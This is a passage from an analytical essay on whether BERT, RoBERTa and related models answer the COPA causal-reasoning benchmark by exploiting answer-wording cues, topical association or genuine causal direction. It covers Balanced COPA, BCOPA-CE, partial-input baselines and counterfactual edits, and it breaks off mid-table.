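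BERT lost only two points when it was trained on Balanced COPA. It had fallen to chance when Niven and Kao balanced the argument test, but they balanced the test questions, while Kavumba and colleagues balanced only the training questions. Still, a model that learned only answer cues would have had nothing to learn from Balanced COPA and would have scored about 50% on any test.

### How much of the change is luck

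The table below gives the change in each score relative to ordinary COPA training, with a standard error calculated from the spread between runs. Because each average comes from only three runs, a change has to be roughly three or four times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Change in accuracy (points) | All of Balanced COPA | Half of it, equal training size |
| --- | --- | --- |
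| BERT, overall | −2.0 (error 1.6) | −2.2 (error 2.0) |
| BERT, Easy | −9.2 (error 2.6) | −7.1 (error 2.8) |
| BERT, Hard | +2.5 (error 1.5) | +0.9 (error 2.3) |
| RoBERTa, overall | +1.3 (error 0.5) | −1.6 (error 1.4) |
| RoBERTa, Easy | −2.7 (error 1.4) | −4.2 (error 0.9) |
| RoBERTa, Hard | +3.7 (error 1.2) | +0.1 (error 2.0) |

The clearest result is that BERT answered about 17 fewer of the 190 Easy questions correctly. It also lost seven points when it trained on half the data. The loss on the Easy questions is what one would expect if BERT had been using cues that no longer helped.

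BERT's gain on the Hard questions is much less certain. It is about 8 questions out of 310, and changing the random seed alone moves BERT's score on ordinary COPA by about that many. When the training sets are the same size, the gain shrinks to about 3 questions. RoBERTa's gain is larger, at 11 or 12 questions, but it disappears when the training sets are the same size. Kavumba and colleagues found a similar gain in 2021, from 83.9% to 88.1% for RoBERTa-large and from 71.3% to 78.1% for the smaller RoBERTa-base. The gain is therefore probably real, but those models also trained on twice as many questions, which could explain it.

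The equal-size comparison may have hidden a benefit from balancing. Answers appear twice in Balanced COPA, so half of it has fewer different answers than ordinary COPA. The reduced variety seems to have hurt ALBERT, a relative of BERT that Kavumba and colleagues added in 2020. ALBERT scored 92.1% after ordinary training, 92.3% after training on all of Balanced COPA and 86.7% after training on half of it. On the Hard questions its score fell from 91.1% to 87.1%, although the paper says that balanced training improves scores there even at equal size.

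Changes of one or two points in the overall score mean very little. Li, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CausalBERT*, repeated the comparison, and BERT-large rose from 77.8% to 80.0% while RoBERTa-large moved from 90.3% to 90.2%. Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2021), in *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning by Adversarial Training and Data Augmentation*, trained RoBERTa-large on COPA with 20 different seeds. After they dropped the two best and two worst runs, the scores on one set of COPA questions still ranged from 82.8% to 88.8%. With that much variation, two averages of three runs would typically differ by about 1.5 points even if the training data stayed the same.

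### A test on balanced questions

In a more direct test, Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ordinary COPA questions, cues included, and tested it on original questions together with their mirrored copies. A model that used only cues in the answers would score exactly 50%, as in the balanced argument test. RoBERTa averaged 81.7%, and its worst retained run scored 76.5%.

To average 81.7%, RoBERTa must have answered both versions correctly in at least 63% of the pairs, even if it got one version right in all the remaining pairs. In the pairs it got fully right, it changed its answer when the premise changed, which a preference for certain words in the answers cannot explain. Its scores on two sets of ordinary COPA questions averaged about 86%. The difference of about four points may be because cues stopped helping or because the mirrored questions are a little harder.

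This is the closest COPA equivalent of the argument test that BERT failed, and RoBERTa passed it without any training on balanced data. The same figure for BERT would be useful, since BERT depended more heavily on cues.

### What the models knew before training on COPA

If the models relate premises to answers, most of that ability should already exist after pretraining, and several experiments looked for it there.

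Kavumba and colleagues froze BERT and RoBERTa and trained only a support vector machine on COPA. This simple classifier separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, so if it works, the network must already place plausible pairs apart from implausible ones. The table compares this approach with full fine-tuning, using all of Balanced COPA.

| Model | Classifier only, COPA (%) | Classifier only, Balanced COPA (%) | Fine-tuned, Balanced COPA (%) |
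| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 71.7 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.4 | 76.7 | 89.0 |

Training the whole network improves on a simple classifier by only four points for BERT and by twelve for RoBERTa. Balanced training also reduces the BERT classifier's gap between Easy and Hard questions from 14.2 points to 3.5.

Without any training on COPA, BERT-large answered 65.0% of the questions correctly using its next-sentence score, and the smaller BERT-base answered 66.4% correctly. These results reflect what the models learned in pretraining, but they are almost the same as the 65.4% achieved in 2011 using word counts from weblog stories, so they could come from matching topics.

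RoBERTa did much better without training. Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, joined each premise and answer into one sentence with "because" or "so", for example "The man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot". They hid the words of the premise one at a time and asked RoBERTa how probable each hidden word was, given the rest of the sentence. The score for an answer a is

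S(a) = Σₖ log P(pₖ | the sentence without pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th word of the premise. The answer that makes the premise more predictable wins. Both answers are judged by how well they predict the same premise words, so an answer gains nothing directly from containing common words.

RoBERTa got 74.0% right with this method, and 80.0% when the researchers hid runs of up to four words, not just single words. They compared run lengths on the test questions, which can inflate the best score, but limits of three and five words gave 79.0% and 79.4%. When they removed the premise and scored the answers alone, RoBERTa got 54.6%, or about 23 more right answers than guessing would give. Most of the 80% must therefore come from the relation between premise and answer. Swapping "so" and "because" lowered the score to 64.4%, so RoBERTa was sensitive to which event the sentence presented as the cause,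 but it still did much better than chance with the wrong word.

Pretraining text might include material related to COPA, but this is unlikely to explain an 80% score. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the concern for newer models, because COPA's source articles date mainly from August and September 2008. Reading an article that suggested a question's topic is very different from seeing the question and its answer.

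### "To a certain degree when forced to"

BERT's 74.5% after balanced training is good evidence that it uses the premise, but it learned the task only to a modest degree. It answers only about 15 more of the 500 questions correctly than the best word-counting system. BERT and that system score about the same on the Easy questions, at 74.7% and 75.3% respectively. BERT scores 5.4 points higher on the Hard questions, a difference of about 17 questions.

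Kavumba and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why BERT still did well on COPA after balancing but failed on arguments. They suggest that following an argument takes complex reasoning, while COPA "can be largely solved with associative reasoning", as the word-counting systems show. If they are right, BERT may have learned only to solve COPA by association, as those systems do.

The words "when forced to" are harder to defend, because they imply that the cues had kept BERT from learning the task and that removing them made it learn. Kavumba and colleagues speculate that cues distracted the models from pairs of causally related events. But BERT trained on ordinary COPA already got 71.9% of the Hard questions right, even though the wording of their answers was on the whole misleading. When trained on a balanced set of the same size, it got 72.8%. BERT seems to have learned the cues in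 addition to whatever else it knew. Removing them from training lowered its score on Easy questions without reliably raising its score on Hard ones.

The case for RoBERTa is much stronger. After balanced training, it scored 89%, with about 88 more correct answers than the best word-counting system and no difference between Easy and Hard questions. It also did well without balanced training, scoring 80% with no COPA training and 82% on balanced questions after ordinary training.

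### Sensitivity to cue words

Accuracy shows only indirectly whether a model pays less attention to a cue. Kavumba and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the score of an answer responds to small changes in each word. A network represents each word t as a vector xₜ of 1,024 numbers, and the gradient ∂y/∂xₜ tells how much the score y would change if those numbers moved slightly. The sensitivity to a word is its share of the total:

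s(t) = ‖∂y/∂xₜ‖ / Σᵤ ‖∂y/∂xᵤ‖

where u runs over all the words in the input. They averaged this over the test questions and compared BERT trained on COPA with BERT trained on Balanced COPA. These five cue words lost the most influence.

| Word | Productivity (%) | Share after COPA (%) | Share after Balanced COPA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| woman | 25 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| mother | 75 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
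| went | 73 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| down | 71 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| into | 40 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

The changes are in the expected direction, since most of these words were good predictors in the original answers, but except for "woman" they are around one percentage point or less. None of the five words had an unusually large share to begin with. A COPA premise and answer together average about 11 words, so an equal share would be 6 to 9%, depending on whether punctuation and special markers count.

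The list also contains the five largest drops among many words, and some drops would occur by chance. It includes none of the five most widespread cues, such as "a" and "the". The pattern was unclear for weaker cues, and RoBERTa showed no visible trend. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a word's vector, which can differ from the effect of removing the word. The test is consistent with BERT relying less on cues after balanced training, but BERT's nine-point loss on the Easy questions is much better evidence.

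### Does BERT use the relevant knowledge?

Another way to defend the models, besides testing them with cues removed, is to look inside them for signs that they use relevant knowledge. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tried this in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, using CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five answers per question.

CommonsenseQA comes from ConceptNet, a large collection of facts linking concepts, such as that birds can be found in the countryside. A question about a bird might offer "cage", "windowsill" and "countryside", all of which ConceptNet lists as places for birds, plus two unrelated answers. The rest of the question determines which of the three is right. Cui and colleagues studied 1,147 questions that mention the main concept by name. Half are about where things are, and 162 are about cause and effect.

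They measured the link between an answer and the question's main concept in two ways. The first uses attention weights. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. When the network updates a word's vector, each head assigns weights that determine how much that word draws on every other word. A high weight from "countryside" to "bird" means the vector for "countryside" takes in a lot from "bird".

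A high weight need not affect the model's choice, so the second measure, the attribution score, estimates its influence. It multiplies each weight α by the average gradient of the output F as all the head's weights grow from zero to their actual values:

A(α) = α · ∫₀¹ ∂F(xα)/∂α dx

Cui and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. If an attention weight is large but changing it doesn't affect the output, its attribution score is close to zero.

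The first test identified which word of the question receives the most attention from the right answer. Choosing a question word at random would pick the main concept 10.5% of the time. In the best single head, the main concept received the most attention in 46.8% of questions before fine-tuning and 49.2% after. The averages over all heads were 12.4% and 17.4%. Some heads therefore link answers to the relevant concept even before any training on the task. But the main concept is usually a noun, and a head that attends more to nouns than to words like "the" would also beat a random choice.

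For each head in the top layer, they then found which of the five answers had the strongest link to the main concept and checked whether BERT had chosen it. Guessing would give 20% agreement. Agreement averaged 45.9% when they measured the links by attention weights and 35.7% when they used attribution scores. When they trained only the output layer, agreement by attention weights was 28.4%, so fine-tuning the rest of BERT increased the agreement.

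BERT was also more accurate when more heads agreed on the right answer. When no head in the top layer had its strongest link to the right answer, BERT answered 20.9% of questions correctly. With six heads the figure was 68.2%, and with all twelve it was 100%, although that group had only 36 questions. A simple word count, choosing the answer that appeared most often with the main concept in Wikipedia documents, would have been right on only 18.2% of questions.

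Cui and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on commonsense links to choose its answers, but the correlation between link strength and accuracy does not establish this. Some questions have an answer that fits the main concept especially well, and on those BERT may both form a strong link and answer correctly, even if it doesn't use the link to choose. Strong links could also appear in the top layer because earlier layers have already identified the right answer.

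BERT's design makes this second possibility serious. The classifier reads only the vector of a marker at the start of the input, and the top layer computes that vector from the marker's own attention. Attention from the answer to the main concept in the same layer comes too late to affect the choice. The attribution scores for those links should therefore be zero, and it is unclear why the reported results show a pattern.

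To show that a link causes the answer, researchers have to change the link and see whether the answer changes. Cui and colleagues partly tested this by switching off whole attention heads. BERT's accuracy fell faster when they started with the heads whose links best matched the answers than when they started with the worst. This shows that those heads matter, but a head carries many kinds of information, and switching it off removes all of them. A more precise experiment would block only the link between the answer and the main concept, in layers early enough to affect the answer, and compare the result with blocking an equally strong link to an irrelevant word.

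## The case that the models learn association, not cause and effect

A model trained on balanced questions has to use the premise, but it could do this just by picking the answer closest to the premise in topic. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, argue that BERT and its successors rely heavily on this method. In their tests, BERT's answers hardly depended on whether a question asked for a cause or an effect. RoBERTa's answers depended on it more, though less than its COPA score suggests.

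### How far similarity alone gets

Han and Wang took a BERT-based model that rates how similar two texts are in meaning, and used it to answer COPA. It got 66.8% right. BERT fine-tuned on COPA got 69.5%, which is only 13 or 14 more right answers out of 500. (This is lower than the 76.5% that Kavumba and colleagues reported. Han and Wang trained each model with 20 random seeds and averaged the runs that had at least learned the training questions.)

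*Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) points out that people wrote the wrong options in COPA and a similar test by hand, and that these options are only weakly related to the event in question. A model can therefore often use similarity to reject the wrong answer without examining the right one closely.

The 66.8% shows only that similarity could account for most of BERT's performance, because two systems with nearly the same score may get different questions right. Similarity could not account for RoBERTa's 86.3%, which is almost 100 more right answers.

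### The premise as a third answer

Han and Wang then added a third answer to each test question, without retraining the models. In one version, the added answer was the premise itself, which is identical to the premise but cannot be its own cause or effect. In a control version, it was a wrong answer from a randomly chosen question.

| System | Two answers (%) | With a random third answer (%) | With the premise as third answer (%) |
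| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal phrases plus multi-word expressions | 70.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| BERT-large | 69.5 | 59.3 | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| ALBERT | 88.0 | 86.7 | 71.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6 | 90.8 | 77.9 |

Guessing among three answers would give 33% accuracy, so BERT, at 11.6%, must have favoured the copy. The models score each answer separately, so adding a third answer doesn't change the first two scores, and accuracy falls only when the new answer outscores the right one. The copy outscored the right answer on 83% of the questions that BERT had answered correctly and 23% of those that RoBERTa had. A random sentence did so on 15% and 3%, respectively.

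The word-counting system barely changed. It relies on words that appear on either side of a causal phrase, and people rarely write that something caused itself.

This test's weakness is that the added answer is unlike anything in the training data. None of the 500 training questions pairs a sentence with itself, so fine-tuning never lowered the score of such a pair. A model could therefore have learned a good deal about causes and effects without learning that nothing causes itself.

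The result also counts against the simplest version of Han and Wang's claim. A model that ranked answers purely by similarity would choose the copy every time and score 0%. BERT came fairly close to that score, but RoBERTa got two thirds of the questions right.

### Hiding whether the question asks for a cause

The models can tell whether a question asks for a cause or an effect only from the order of the two sentences, so Han and Wang randomized that order for each test question. About half of the questions kept the right order. The rest were reversed, which amounted to asking for a cause where COPA asks for an effect, or vice versa.

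They reasoned that neither answer is correct when the question is the wrong way round, so a model that took the question into account should split evenly between the two. RoBERTa would then keep its usual accuracy on half of the questions and score 50% on the rest:

½ · 86.3 + ½ · 50 ≈ 68.2

It actually scored 82.8%. If its accuracy on the questions in the right order was unchanged, it still chose COPA's official answer for about 79% of the reversed ones. BERT scored 69.0%, only half a point below its normal result, and the same calculation suggests it chose the official answer for about 60% of the reversed questions. The word-counting system scored 61.1%, close to the expected 60.4%.

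This is strong evidence that the order made almost no difference to BERT, but the 68% standard is too strict. In one COPA question, a bottle is tipped and the choices are that the liquid pours out or that it freezes. If someone asked what *caused* the bottle to tip, neither answer would be right, but most people forced to choose would probably pick the pouring because it at least has something to do with tipping. A model that could tell causes from effects might do the same. RoBERTa's 82.8% therefore reflects how seldom COPA requires telling cause from effect as much as it reflects RoBERTa's own ability.

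RoBERTa was more sensitive to causal direction when Tamborrino and colleagues marked it with "because" or "so" and did not fine-tune the model. Explicit causal words may be a clearer signal than sentence order. Fine-tuning on COPA may also teach a model that the order rarely matters.

### A cause and an effect of the same event

A fairer test needs two answers that are both related to the premise, so that only the type of question determines which is correct. Han and Wang built one called BCOPA-CE. For each of the 500 COPA test questions, fluent English speakers wrote a cause if the original answer was an effect, or an effect if it was a cause. For example, COPA gives "I felt guilty" as the effect of "The accident was my fault", and the writers added a cause, "I was absent-minded". Each pair of answers appears in two questions, one about the cause and one about the effect, which makes 1,000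 questions.

People find BCOPA-CE no harder than COPA. The majority vote of three people was correct on 98% of COPA questions, 99% of the BCOPA-CE questions that keep the original right answer, and 100% of those where the new answer is right.

A model that ignores the type of question scores exactly 50%. Write s(x, y) for the score of a pair with x in the position of the cause and y in the position of the effect. For a premise p with cause c and effect e, the model makes these comparisons:

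- Asked for the cause, it compares s(c, p) with s(e, p).
- Asked for the effect, it compares s(p, c) with s(p, e).

If order makes no difference, s(x, y) equals s(y, x) and the two comparisons are the same. The model then gives the same answer to both questions and gets only one right, however good it is at finding related events.

An accuracy above 50% also sets a minimum for how often a model got both questions of a pair right. Let b be the share of pairs with both answers right and n the share with neither right. The remaining pairs have one right answer out of two, so the accuracy A is

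A = b + ½ · (1 − b − n)

and therefore

b = 2A − 1 + n

Because n cannot be negative, b is at least 2A − 1.

BERT scored 51.5%, close to what a model that ignored the question would get. That score guarantees only that it got both questions right in at least 3% of the pairs. RoBERTa scored 73.0%, so it got both right in at least 46% of the pairs. In those pairs it changed its answer correctly when only the type of question changed, which neither similarity nor the wording of the answers can explain. But it scored 13 points lower than on COPA, even though people find the two tests equally easy.

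DeBERTa-large beat RoBERTa by five points on COPA but scored slightly lower than RoBERTa on BCOPA-CE, at 72.3%. ALBERT did best on BCOPA-CE, at 80.5%. This may be because its pretraining, unlike BERT's and RoBERTa's, included detecting whether two consecutive passages were in the wrong order.

A second laboratory also found a large gap between the two tests. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification*, Hosseini, Broniatowski and Diab (2021) at first left the question type out of the input, and their models scored close to 50%, as the test's design guarantees. They then added "It is because" or "As a result" to the input. BERT scored 51.5% and RoBERTa 56.5%, presumably with these phrases, since a model cannot move away from 50% without them.

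Their RoBERTa was weak, scoring only 74.1% on COPA, with large differences between runs. A better comparison is the version they trained further on about 70,000 statements from GLUCOSE, a collection of causal explanations for events in short stories. It scored 85.7% on COPA, about the same as Han and Wang's RoBERTa, but 66.1% on BCOPA-CE. Even after this training, it was much better at finding the related event than at telling whether the question asked for a cause or an effect.

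### What balanced training does to direction

The mirrored questions from *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* keep the original question type (cause or effect), so a model can answer both versions by picking whichever answer fits the premise better. Balancing therefore rewards a model for using the premise, but not for distinguishing causes from effects.

Han and Wang found that training on Balanced COPA made the models worse at telling cause from effect. RoBERTa's score on the Hard questions rose from 83.1% to 87.0%, but its score on BCOPA-CE fell from 73.0% to 69.2%. ALBERT's BCOPA-CE score fell by nine points, and it became much easier to mislead with a copy of the premise. Han and Wang suggest that seeing each pair of answers twice makes the models more likely to pick up on similarity of meaning.

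RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points is small, and Han and Wang do not report how much BCOPA-CE scores varied between runs. However, all four models lost points. RoBERTa's 89% after balanced training is therefore good evidence that it relates the answers to the premise, but not that it knows which event is the cause.

### A penalty for ignoring the order

To make the models use the type of question, Han and Wang added a second term to the training loss:

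L = (1 − λ) · L_CE + λ · (z₀ʳ − z₁ʳ)²

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, z₀ʳ and z₁ʳ are the scores of the two answers when the cause and effect positions are reversed, and λ is 0.01. The new term is zero when these two scores are equal.

A model that ignores order has the same preference in both directions. Strengthening that preference lowers the first term but raises the second, so both can be small only if the model's scores depend on the order. The table gives accuracy on BCOPA-CE after each kind of training, and its last column applies the 2A − 1 rule to the models trained with the penalty.

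| Model | COPA (%) | Balanced COPA (%) | COPA with penalty (%) | Pairs wholly right with penalty, at least (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 51.5 | 51.1 | 64.1 | 28 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.0 | 69.2 | 83.9 | 68 |
| ALBERT | 80.5 | 71.4 | 86.7 | 73 |
| DeBERTa-large | 72.3 | 69.8 | 86.3 | 73 |

Scores on the ordinary COPA test rose as well, by between 0.6 and 1.6 points.

These gains came from the same 500 training questions. The penalty trains a model to treat order as relevant, but not to know which order is right for events outside the training set. Most of the knowledge that absent-mindedness comes before an accident and guilt after it must have come from elsewhere, most likely pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently left much of it unused. If so, RoBERTa's 73% understates what it had learned about causal direction, and "the models learn association" describes what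 COPA rewards better than what RoBERTa can do. The description fits BERT better, since it reached only 64% even with the penalty.

Part of the gain may also come from models learning from COPA what causes and effects typically look like, and combining this with the type of question. Even without the premise, "I felt guilty" sounds like a reaction and "I was absent-minded" sounds like a background circumstance. Balancing the words doesn't prevent this, because each answer is right for one type of question and wrong for the other. Giving a model the answers and the type of question without the premise would test this explanation, but Han and Wang report no such baseline.

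Han and Wang give one example of how the penalty changed a model's choice. The premise is that a man's voice projected clearly throughout an auditorium, and the correct cause is that he spoke into the microphone. Without the penalty, DeBERTa chose correctly in COPA, where the other answer was that he greeted the audience, but not in BCOPA-CE, where the other answer was that everyone heard him. With the penalty, it chose correctly both times. Han and Wang then hid each word of the correct answer in turn to see which mattered most in the COPA version. "He" and "spoke" mattered most to the model trained without the penalty, and "microphone" to the model trained with it. A person would also pick "microphone", but a single example could easily be lucky.

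### Before and because

Every BCOPA-CE question offers one event that comes before the premise and one that comes after it, so someone who knew only the usual order of events could answer all 1,000 correctly. Causes normally come before their effects, but so do many events that aren't causes. For example, a driver gets into the car before an accident, but people don't usually call that the cause. BCOPA-CE never offers an earlier event of this kind as a wrong answer, so RoBERTa's success on it could come entirely from knowing what usually happens first.

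Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ROCK*, tried to separate causing from merely occurring together. They borrowed the methods that statisticians use to estimate the effect of a treatment when they cannot run a controlled trial. In their example, E₁ is that Alice entered a restaurant and E₂ is that she ordered a pizza. The strength of the causal link is

Δ = P(E₁ ≺ E₂) − P(¬E₁ ≺ E₂)

where ≺ means "comes before" and ¬E₁ means that E₁ did not happen. The formula is supposed to capture how much more likely the pizza becomes if Alice enters the restaurant. In Pearl's notation, that is P(E₂ | do(E₁)) − P(E₂ | do(¬E₁)).

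Simply comparing people who enter restaurants with people who don't would give the wrong answer. Those who enter are more likely to be hungry, and hungry people order more pizza anyway. To correct for such differences, ROCK uses language models in four steps:

1. It generates events that could have come before E₁, such as Alice being hungry.
2. It generates alternatives to E₁, such as Alice going home.
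3. It keeps only the alternatives that are about as likely as E₁ was, given each of the earlier events.
4. It estimates how likely E₂ is to follow E₁ and subtracts the average for the alternatives it kept.

The third step is the important one. *COLA* (2023), a successor that also takes the surrounding story into account, describes it with a list of probabilities, one for each earlier event x:

q(E₁) = ( P(E₁ | x₁), P(E₁ | x₂), … )

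An alternative is comparable if its list differs from this one by less than a fixed threshold. For example, going home is comparable to entering a restaurant if hunger, tiredness and the other earlier events make the two about equally likely. Any remaining difference in the chance of pizza is then less likely to be due to hunger.

ROCK answers a COPA question by picking the option with the larger Δ. It got 56.4% of the test questions right without any training on COPA, while three versions without the matching step got between 52.0% and 54.0%. On questions made from GLUCOSE, two versions with matching scored 66.5% and 69.7%, while those without it scored between 56.8% and 65.8%. Matching scored higher on both sets of questions, but its 2.4-point lead on COPA over the best version without it is only 12 questions, and 56.4% is lower than the simplest word counts achieved in 2011.

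ROCK is therefore more useful for defining what a causal test should measure than for answering COPA questions. It can only correct for earlier events that the language model generates. *Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control* (2025) adds that *COLA* loses the order of events when it merges them from several points in time. *COLA*'s estimates also depend on Zhang and colleagues' use of a model to predict which of two events comes first, so when that model gets the order wrong, the causal estimates are wrong too.

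### Later tests of direction

More recent experiments have tested whether language models confuse cause with temporal order. For *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) wrote or adapted 600 pairs of sentences and joined each pair with "so", "because", "then" and "after", in both orders. Fifteen native speakers rated every combination, and the highest-rated connective counted as the correct answer. Word associations were about equally strong in the causal, temporal and unrelated pairs, so they could not help a model distinguish the three.

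GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, averaged 72% in its best setting. The models did best where "so" was right and the cause came first. They often chose "so" where people preferred "then", as one would expect if they treated "before" as "because". However, the difference between the two words is a matter of degree, and people may also have disagreed on some of the cases the models got wrong. Miliani and colleagues did not test any models trained to reason at length before answering.

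To remove everyday knowledge from the problem, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, invented 100 events with names like "event12". They trained Llama 2 models on statements about which event came first, then asked which caused which. At first the models relied on the order in which a sentence mentioned the events, an even simpler cue than the order in which they happened. When the training sentences always mentioned X before Y, the smallest model inferred that X caused Y in 92.6% of cases if the test sentence also put X first, but in only 1.9% if it read "Y is caused by X". The same model made the opposite mistake when the training sentences put Y first, as in "Y followed X".

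Varying the order in which events were mentioned in even 10% of the training sentences reduced this habit. The models then tended to predict that X caused Y because X happened earlier, and larger models did so more often. Joshi and colleagues compare the error rate with a chance level of one third, because the options are that X caused Y, Y caused X, or neither. That baseline is low, because the smallest model had usually learned that a later event cannot cause an earlier one, and a model that rules out that option and picks at random between the other two would choose "X caused Y" half the time. Training with explicit statements that some events did not cause others largely corrected the error, so the models could learn the distinction when the data required it.

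Stories produce a similar effect. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) found that models answered causal questions very well when a story told events in causal order, but still relied on the order of telling when the story reversed it. The difference disappeared when the models first wrote out a diagram of causes and answered from the diagram alone. When they were given the story again, they went back to relying on the order of telling.

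A model can have information about causal direction and still answer wrongly. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) paired questions such as "does c cause e" and "does e cause c", and trained a simple classifier on the internal states of eight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used 80 questions set in imaginary worlds where the facts contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The classifier recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

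A classifier can read a signal that the model does not use, and changing only the signal's strength did not reliably change the answers. But in one model, copying the whole internal state from a matching question where common sense was right corrected 57% of the wrong answers. On a smaller scale, RoBERTa's 11-point gain from Han and Wang's penalty also suggests that the model had information about direction that its ordinary COPA answers did not show.

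## What it shows when a model answers without the question

Much of the evidence for artefacts comes from partial-input baselines, such as the RoBERTa model that scored 59.6% on COPA without seeing the premises. Such a score shows that a model could do fairly well while ignoring part of the question, but not that a model given the whole question does ignore that part. Researchers have tested this by changing the part the baseline didn't see and checking whether the full-input model's answer changes. RoBERTa's answer usually changes, though how often depends on the dataset.

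### From "could ignore" to "does ignore"

The argument from a baseline to a verdict on the full model has four steps:

1. A model trained on the answers alone scores well above chance.
2. The answers therefore contain patterns that help to identify the right one.
3. Fine-tuning strengthens any pattern that helps.
4. A model trained on complete questions therefore relies on those patterns and ignores the premise.

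The fourth step can be false even if the first three are true, because the premise also contains helpful patterns, and fine-tuning strengthens the model's use of those too. The answer-only model is a separate network that never had a premise to use, so its score is evidence about the dataset.

Suppose an answer-only model gets 70 out of 100 questions right and a full model gets 90. The full model may rely on the wording of the answers for those 70 questions and use the premise only for the others, or it may use the premise for all 100. We can't tell which from the two scores.

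The same gap appears in recent work on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best ending for a short description. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the descriptions or replaced them with filler text. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, which they took as a sign that the description contributes nothing to the task. But one of their models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, chose correctly 84% of the time with the description and 62% without it. A model that used every description and never made a mistake would still agree with Qwen's no-description choices 62% of the time, because those choices were right. Qwen's actual agreement with itself was 71%, so most of it is no evidence of ignoring anything. (HellaSwag does have serious flaws, including implausible wrong endings in most questions.)

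Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, were more careful about this step. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers on 19 benchmarks for large language models from features such as counts of words and word pairs. On nine of the benchmarks, the classifiers matched the right answers noticeably more often than chance. They then checked whether 44 language models did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Writer seemed to, but after correction for multiple comparisons the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.1. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, partly because those questions may simply be easier, which is also a problem with COPA's Easy subset.

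### Editing the context

A better test keeps the part of the input that contains the artefacts and changes the rest so that the correct answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this for natural language inference (NLI) in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In NLI, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

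One study fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on two datasets, SNLI and δ-NLI. SNLI has 570,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise taken from a photo caption and a hypothesis. δ-NLI adds a third sentence that makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, a third sentence saying that he is browsing a menu makes the hypothesis less likely. RoBERTa got 91% on SNLI and 82% on the SNLI-based part of δ-NLI. It still got 70% on SNLI when given only the hypothesis, and 65% on that part of δ-NLI when given only the third sentence.

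Srikanth and Rudinger then picked 600 examples that either the partial-input RoBERTa or a simple classifier based on words and short phrases had got right. These were the examples most likely to contain artefacts. The researchers edited each context by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The edited premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara.

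| Original label | Label after editing | RoBERTa-base accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| Less likely | More likely | 76 |
| More likely | Less likely | 75 |

A model that only followed the artefacts would tend to repeat the original label and score far below chance. The word-based classifier did this, scoring 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24% on the others. RoBERTa averaged 73% and 75.5%, so it was using the context.

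The paper describes these results as consistently above 70%, but one is 42%. Each SNLI row has 50 examples, so 42% means 21 right answers. That is more than 30 points below every other row, a gap too large to be luck. One possible reason is that people who write neutral hypotheses often add a detail the caption doesn't mention, and RoBERTa may have learned to treat such details as a sign of "neutral" even after an edit has supplied them.

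The averages are also lower than RoBERTa's ordinary scores, but some of the edited examples are debatable. A second person labelled them without seeing the intended answers, and the agreement for SNLI was a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, or about 85% of the examples. 73% is below that, so the model may still rely on artefacts to some extent. The title's "they don't" is too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger's own conclusion, that models overcome the artefacts "in many, but not all, cases", fits the numbers better.

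### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Writing edits by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the edits for ten datasets. They took examples where a model had found some relation between the two parts of the input, such as entailment or contradiction, and replaced one part with the corresponding part of a randomly chosen example. The two parts are then almost always unrelated, so a model that uses both should change its answer. They defined a model's attentiveness as the share of its answers that changed.

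The table shows some of their results. The third column shows how far RoBERTa-large, trained on one part alone, beat a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Dataset | Task | One part alone, gain (points) | BERT-large, answers changed (%) | RoBERTa-large, answers changed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | Inference | 3.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WANLI | Inference | 3.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
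| MNLI | Inference | 24.3 | 64.3 | 69.8 |
| QQP | Spotting paraphrases | 14.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| PAWS | Spotting paraphrases | 0.0 | 85.9 | 78.7 |
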